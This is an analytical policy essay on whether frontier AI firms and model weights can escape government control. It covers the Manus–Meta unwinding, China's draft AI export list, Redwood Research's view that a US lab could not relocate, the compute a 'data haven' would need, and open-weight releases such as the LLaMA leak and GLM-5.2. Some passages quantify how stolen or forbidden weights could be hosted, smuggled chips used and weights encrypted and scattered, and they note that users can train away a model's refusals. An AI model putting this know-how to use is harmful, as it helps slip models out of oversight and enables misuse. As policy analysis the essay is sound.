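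Zhou also thinks the sale raised problems under China's rules on exporting technology and transferring data. The commerce ministry had mentioned both subjects in January, but the April order relied on the investment measures.

Trivium China wondered how the government would enforce the order when neither Manus nor Meta was in China. But the two founders were in China and could not leave. Some investors, such as the internet company Tencent, also had far more to lose there than their share of $2 billion. China's main legal hook seems to have been people. Enforcement might have been much harder if Xiao and Ji had ignored the summons and stayed in Singapore.

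By June Meta had cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus announced it would operate independently again and delete the data certain users had generated since 29 December, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Former investors bought the company back for $2 billion. Benchmark didn't take part, and Tencent bought its old stake and became the largest shareholder, according to a source close to Manus in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

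That month RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, said that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. The authorities had lifted the ban on Xiao by October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The company had just raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, as TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) reported.

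The move partly succeeded. Manus kept its Singapore headquarters, and its annualised revenue reportedly rose from $100 million to about $500 million in the six months after Meta bought it. But it lost its American owner and its main American investor. It was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The Chinese government allowed the company to operate from Singapore but not to come under American ownership.

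Manus may also have been unlucky to attract so much attention. Gordon suggests that its technology was not especially strategic, and that Beijing acted because the company was so obviously trying to shed its Chinese identity. A small company that moved quietly might still succeed, but the developer of a frontier model would very likely be noticed.

Chinese founders now have less freedom to move their companies abroad. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, the government can stop people from leaving China if it suspects that they have exported or sold technology illegally and put the country's industry or technology at risk. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) adds that China had reportedly already prevented senior AI engineers from travelling abroad. Gordon and Trivium China think that such pressure could lead founders to start their companies outside China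 in the first place.

### China's draft list of October 2026

With Manus, the Chinese government had to undo a completed sale. In October it proposed a control that would apply earlier, when a company sends its technology abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the 16 October draft would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

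The Chinese draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A developer in Hangzhou could run a restricted model on a server there to answer a Brazilian customer's questions without a licence, but would need one to put the weights on a server in São Paulo. The American letter to Anthropic in June 2026 also covered customers' access. The Chinese draft does much less damage to a developer's foreign sales, while still restricting the copy of the weights that a data haven would hold.

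Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A company that wanted to publish a new restricted model would presumably still need some form of permission first. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, so they cannot rush them out before the list becomes final, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

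If this list had existed in early 2025, Manus might have needed permission to take its agent software to Singapore. A licence requirement would not have stopped the 40 engineers from going there and writing similar software, although exit bans could have.

### Why an American laboratory probably could not leave

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers a frontier AI company that wants to escape the American government's influence, perhaps because of strict regulation or a dispute like the one Anthropic had with the Pentagon over contract terms. Redwood assumes the company would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property. If it still rented computers from an American cloud company, for example, the government could put pressure on that supplier.

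The president could stop the chips from leaving. Taking advanced chips out of the United States counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, and the president can tighten the controls without asking Congress. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would have to move millions, most of them from large data centres that the government could easily watch.

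A company could abandon its American chips and buy new ones abroad. But chipmakers in other countries depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could threaten to cut off any that supplied the company. Redwood thinks the company would need a completely new supply chain.

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company setting up in another country would have to deal with foreigners, if only to rent a building, so Redwood expects the law to apply. Redwood believes the president could use it to block transfers of money, equipment and model weights, and anyone who defied the order could go to prison.

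Any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States, as nearly every large international bank does, would have to refuse the company. The company might struggle even to pay salaries. Cloud companies, shippers and advisers could also get into legal trouble if they helped it move.

Individual employees could leave with their own savings, but hundreds or thousands of them could not move in secret. Redwood doubts that they could compete with the companies that stayed using only what they remembered. If they took the weights illegally, investigators would suspect them when a very capable model appeared abroad without a long training run to explain it.

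Redwood also expects the government to use these powers, even against a company moving to an allied country, because both parties treat leadership in AI as a national security issue. Blocking the move would be legally easier than nationalising the company. If this is right, a developer that threatens to leave over a regulation is probably bluffing, which is another reason to discount OpenAI's warnings about where development will go.

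### Objections to the argument

American law can control model weights, though some critics doubt it. It normally does not, since the government does not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But in June the government imposed an immediate control on two models, which also restricted what Anthropic could do with any copies abroad.

Redwood's claim about emergency powers is weaker when applied to weights alone, because the emergency law exempts "informational materials". Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit over the June order that AI models fall under this exemption, but no court has decided the question. The exemption would not cover shipments of chips, so most of Redwood's argument still stands. Redwood says a recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs doesn't undermine its argument either, because tariffs are taxes, while the company would face an outright ban.

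Another objection is that a developer could move its head office to Europe and keep using data centres in the United States. This would be practical while relations were good, but the company would still depend on American suppliers. It might even be worse off, because the June letter treated any organisation incorporated outside the United States as a foreign person. Under a similar order, a developer that had moved to Paris might need a licence to use its own weights in Virginia.

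Critics also ask why a government that has allowed chip sales to China and helped build data centres in the Gulf would stop a laboratory from leaving. Redwood replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, and that the government can end them later but would find it much harder to bring back a company that had left. This seems a good answer, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips showed that the government's leniency had limits.

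A slower departure is more plausible. Today's chips will be out of date in a few years, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, so a company could gradually install its new chips in other countries. But American export law can apply to products made abroad with American technology, as in the Bosch case, and the government would have several years to notice the move. Officials had already considered this possibility when they wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required some companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

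The best objection is that staff can lawfully leave and take their knowledge with them. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, a French developer, and the American government did not try to stop them. The United States doesn't routinely forbid engineers to travel, although China apparently does. But people who leave this way can start a competitor abroad only by raising new money, finding new chips and training a new model, because the original company and its weights stay behind.

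Even a company that overcame all this would need somewhere to go. China would hardly offer freedom from state control, the EU has strict rules too, and Canada depends heavily on trade with the United States. Redwood's conclusion therefore seems right for a whole company that wants to stay at the frontier. It is less convincing for a single copy of the weights, which somebody could carry out on a disk. The value of that copy would depend on the computers available to run it.

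### What a haven would have to supply

If a model's weights took up 1 TB, a haven that only stored them would need a disk, a locked room and operators determined to keep other people out. HavenCo tried to sell this service.

To run the model, the haven needs chips with enough memory to hold all the weights at once. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, and companies commonly install eight in one server, which gives 1,128 GB:

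8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The weights use 1,000 GB, leaving 128 GB for the software and the text of users' conversations, which is tight but workable. The server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, as much as four or five domestic ovens, and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A small country could easily afford it, as could many companies. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB file would need two such servers.

The number of people a server can handle varies greatly with the model and the software. Suppose a server produces 5,000 tokens a second across all users, and each person needs 20,000 tokens a day, including the model's hidden reasoning. The server could then produce 432 million tokens a day, enough for about 21,600 people if they spread their use evenly through the day. Demand will peak at certain hours, so about 10,000 people is more realistic. Ten servers could serve about 100,000 people, plenty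 for a government agency, a research group or a criminal organisation.

On the same assumptions, a service with 100 million daily users would need about 9,300 servers, or 74,000 chips, which is four times as many as Nvidia announced in its first shipment for Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The servers would draw about 93 megawatts before cooling. Even if the assumptions were off by a factor of two, this would be too much for a small host.

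Training a successor takes even more computing power. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips, which could reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about three months, would draw about 38 megawatts. A successor may need much more computing than that, and a training run ten times as large would take 300,000 of the same chips and about 375 megawatts to finish in the same time. Newer chips are more energy-efficient, but developers have responded by building larger clusters. In September 2026 TechNode reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was planning a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. A frontier company with a million chips, at the low end of what Redwood suggests, would need 1,250 megawatts if each chip drew as much as an H200 with its share of the server. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

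| Purpose | Chips | Power before cooling | Could a small haven supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | None | Almost none | Yes |
| Running one copy | 8 | 10 kilowatts | Yes |
| Running ten copies | 80 | 100 kilowatts | Yes, if it can get the chips |
| Serving 100 million people a day | About 74,000 | About 93 megawatts | No |
| Training a successor with 10²⁶ operations | 30,000 for about three months | About 38 megawatts | Very unlikely |
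| Training one with ten times as many | 300,000 for about three months | About 375 megawatts | No |

Export controls on chips are therefore a poor defence against somebody who wants to run a few copies of a model. A smuggled batch of 2,000 chips would equip 250 servers. Ten servers have about a tenth of the computing power at which a data centre serving Chinese companies needs a licence under the American rule of November 2026. The controls are a serious obstacle to running a mass-market service or training a new frontier model, because either would need a steady supply of chips in quantities that are hard to hide.

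A mass-market service also needs customers who can pay it, which gives their governments another way to apply pressure. A haven is therefore more useful to someone who wants to use a stolen or forbidden model privately than to a commercial developer. Even the private user's model would fall behind as rivals trained better ones, though the user could adapt it with modest equipment. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so adjusting all the parameters of a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 TB, or 15 of these servers.

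A country with enough power and chips to host an entire AI laboratory might be glad to have one, because it would bring investment and give the country some control over technology it now buys from abroad. In 1978, by contrast, a British committee feared that Britain would become a data haven. According to Redwood, the American government would dislike a laboratory's move even to an allied country, because the United States would lose influence over the host. The host might therefore have to choose between the laboratory and its relations with the United States. Zhang sees a similar risk for Singapore, which could face growing pressure from both China and the United States if it becomes the main route by which Chinese AI reaches American companies.

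## Open weights and copies held everywhere

A larger country can put pressure on any country that hosts an AI developer, and Singapore may face this. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need a host, because once thousands of people in many countries have downloaded the file, no government can get every copy back. Publication is therefore the closest thing AI has to a haven like Freenet, which relies on technology instead of a friendly state. Unlike data stored on Freenet, published weights aren't encrypted, so anyone can open them.

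Open-weight models are models that anyone can download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes them from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code.

### How Meta's LLaMA spread

The best-known early case was an accident. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who asked for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which has downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that a variety of these links were soon circulating, and that someone had asked Meta to add one to its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

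The four models had 118 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, they take up about 236 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection could download in a little over five hours.

Users put copies of the model on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models, and Meta sent takedown requests. GitHub applied one copyright notice, dated 20 March (Meta, 2023), to a network of 403 linked repositories (project folders), because Meta alleged that most of them infringed as much as the original. Such notices work only on companies that respond to them. In June two American senators complained that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

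In October 2026 Lambert's lecture still linked to a copy of the largest model on Hugging Face, under an account called "huggyllama". Meta may have stopped looking for copies, since it had little reason to care about the old model after publishing the weights of its next one, Llama 2, in July 2023. A more determined developer or government could have removed more copies from ordinary websites, but not from the disks of people who had already downloaded them.

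### How far open models trail closed ones

In early December 2026 the strongest open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

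The research group Epoch AI, which has its own index, put the average gap at four months in a comparison covering early 2026. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, as the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on two slightly older open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

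These comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies keep to themselves, so the gap between open models and the best closed models is probably larger.

The gap limits how long a government can keep an ability scarce by controlling closed models. Claude Fable 5 had already reached Ergo's score when it came out in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than either. Less than five months after the United States barred foreigners from Fable 5, anyone could download a model that scored higher on Raschka's index. However, the index measures general ability rather than the hacking ability that worried the government.

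Stolen weights also lose value as open models catch up. Someone who hides a stolen frontier model in a haven has an advantage over people using freely downloadable models for perhaps half a year, and must then steal a newer model to regain that advantage.

### Published technology in American export law

American export controls do not normally apply to technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting something on a public website is enough. The regulation makes two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The government could presumably add a third for powerful model weights, but it might then face a First Amendment challenge, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be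 protected speech. No court seems to have decided whether the same is true of weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security was following this practice when it exempted open weights from the AI Diffusion Rule. Yet in the same document it justified controlling closed weights by warning that a thief could copy them and instantly send them anywhere in the world. Publishing weights also makes them available worldwide. The bureau's position makes sense only if open models are less dangerous than the closed ones it wanted to control, or if it thought controlling open models was hopeless.

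CSIS argued that the exemption turned publication into an "escape hatch" for foreign developers who trained on American-controlled chips. Countries that resented the rule would therefore have a reason to support open models, and China, the largest contributor of such models, would gain influence.

The argument is logical, but the government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many developers would have responded this way. Publishing weights is also expensive for a company that earns its money by selling access to its model, though less so for one that sells other things or is trying to win users from better-known rivals. Z.ai, for example, publishes its weights and also sells subscriptions to the same models on its own servers. Its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre.

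Under the regulation's wording, Anthropic could apparently have removed Fable 5 from export control in June by publishing it, though the government would probably have looked for another law to prevent publication. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Were the June releases a response to the order?

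In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) name three releases that followed the order against Anthropic: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, and Fugu Ultra from the Japanese company Sakana AI. They write that all three announcements were responses to the order.

They are mostly right about Z.ai. On Saturday 13 June, the day after the order, the company's founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 in a post regretting the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), a post on a minor website, he set the rollout for 5:21, the minute at which Anthropic had received its order. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, also describes a Saturday launch as unusual, but it connects the timing with a different complaint,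 that Anthropic had quietly put safeguards on AI researchers' use of its models.

The order can only have affected the timing and advertising, because a model with 753 billion parameters can't be trained overnight. That Saturday, Z.ai offered the model only to paying subscribers on its own servers, where it could have cut them off just as Anthropic had cut off its customers. It published the weights on 16 June, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The company's shares had already risen 32.8 per cent the day before (Chang, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*).

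There is less evidence about the other two. The city's computing company made its model by training Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 further, according to IplanRIO's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*. It published the model two days after the order, so it had almost certainly started work on it beforehand. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence about its motive.

Sakana told reporters that its timing was "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026), and it had presented the underlying research that spring. It still advertised Fugu as free of "the risk of export controls". This was a bold promise because Fugu is an online service that divides each task among other companies' models, not a set of weights that customers can download. If some of those models are American, the United States could cut off access to them, and Sakana would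 have to rely on the rest.

The order gave open developers a good argument for their models, but customers were already moving to Chinese models before it. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, were all Chinese in the week Anthropic received the order. He cites their low price. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

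### What a state can still do after publication

Publication ends a state's control over the file, but not over the companies and people who handle it.

| Target | What a state can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Fine it, demand documents or restrict its next release | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Hosting sites | Order them to remove the files | BitTorrent and sites in uncooperative countries |
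| Commercial users | Ban them from using the model, or hold them liable for harm | Companies abroad with no local business |
| Suppliers of computers | Limit chip sales, or forbid cloud companies to run the model | People who already own a few suitable servers |
| Private users | Punish them for crimes they commit with the model | Users it cannot identify |

Restrictions on commercial users and cloud companies would probably have the most effect. GLM-5.2 is a 1.51 TB file, and running it in full takes two eight-chip servers of the kind needed for Kimi K3, so most people use such a model through a company that runs it for them. If a government banned those companies from offering it, ordinary customers would lose access, but a determined group could still run it on its own servers.

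Pressure on the publisher works poorly if the publisher has little to lose. The United States had blacklisted Z.ai before GLM-5.2 came out, and the company reportedly trained the model entirely on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The blacklist restricts what Z.ai can buy from American suppliers, but it didn't stop Americans from downloading the model.

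The EU's AI Act partially exempts open developers. If a provider publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, it does not have to write the technical documentation that other providers keep for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. It must still meet its duties on copyright and training data. The licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so LLaMA's original research licence would not have qualified.

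The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models from late 2025 and early 2026 took fewer than 10²⁵, including Kimi K2.5 at about 5.8 × 10²⁴, so they may well have been exempt. Larger models since then may not be, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold as having systemic risk.

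A foreign provider of an exempt model doesn't need a representative in the EU either, so the Commission has nobody in Europe to contact if the provider ignores its remaining duties.

The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is not yet clear how it would use them against an open developer that broke the rules. It could ask the developer to recall the model, but the developer could withdraw only its own copies. In an earlier case under privacy law, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company said European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights. The authority had little reason to object, since someone who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek.

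### Inspecting a model without an order

Anyone can download open weights, including the authorities that a data haven is supposed to keep out, so a regulator can examine them without an order or the developer's help. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 and concluded that it was probably the most capable open model at its release, though behind the American frontier. The non-profit SaferAI also tested the model, which refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai, the developer, could not have prevented either test. By contrast, the newspapers suing OpenAI had to search its training data on machines that OpenAI provided.

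An inspector who has a model's weights can test it more thoroughly than one who can only send it questions. For example, the inspector can calculate how likely the model is to complete a photographer's caption or a novelist's sentence word for word, which may show whether it has memorised the work. A copyright owner could use this evidence in court, so publishing the weights may expose a developer to lawsuits that secrecy would have prevented.

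However, the training data usually stays secret. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. A developer can therefore publish its weights and still store its training corpus in a haven. Publishing the weights also does not reveal accidents during testing or any stronger, unreleased model. Disclosure duties and inspection orders are still needed to uncover all of this.

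A developer could also encrypt its weights and spread copies over a network of computers in many places. A state would struggle to delete every piece. But a court could still order whoever held the key to hand it over, and the model would have to run on chips in some country, so this method protects a backup much better than a working service.

Once a model's weights are published, a state loses control over how the model is used. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone within hours, but nobody can do this to GLM-5.2. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can train it to accept them, so the developer's last chance to prevent misuse comes before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, because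 the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Not every developer waits, and several Chinese laboratories had told Interconnects that they could upload a model within hours of finishing its training. A government that wants to check models before release therefore needs a rule in place beforehand and power over the developer. China has that power over Z.ai, but the United States largely does not.

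Lambert objects that closed models are not fully under control either, since unauthorised people get access to them and users bypass their safeguards. He also fears that a ban on open models would leave far more powerful models in the hands of one or two companies. The first point is true, but the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw or close an account after discovering misuse. The second is a serious drawback of any ban. Free inspection is probably worth the loss of control for most models. But if a model could help someone carry out a major attack, inspection after publication comes too late, because the state can't withdraw the copies.

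Open models trail closed ones by several months, which gives governments some time to prepare. According to Gordon, institutions in about 15 countries had access to Anthropic's Mythos before the June order so they could look for weaknesses in their software. If open models reach the same hacking ability six or seven months later, the institutions have that long to repair what they find. The order cut off foreign users, which interrupted this work among American allies but did not slow the open models.
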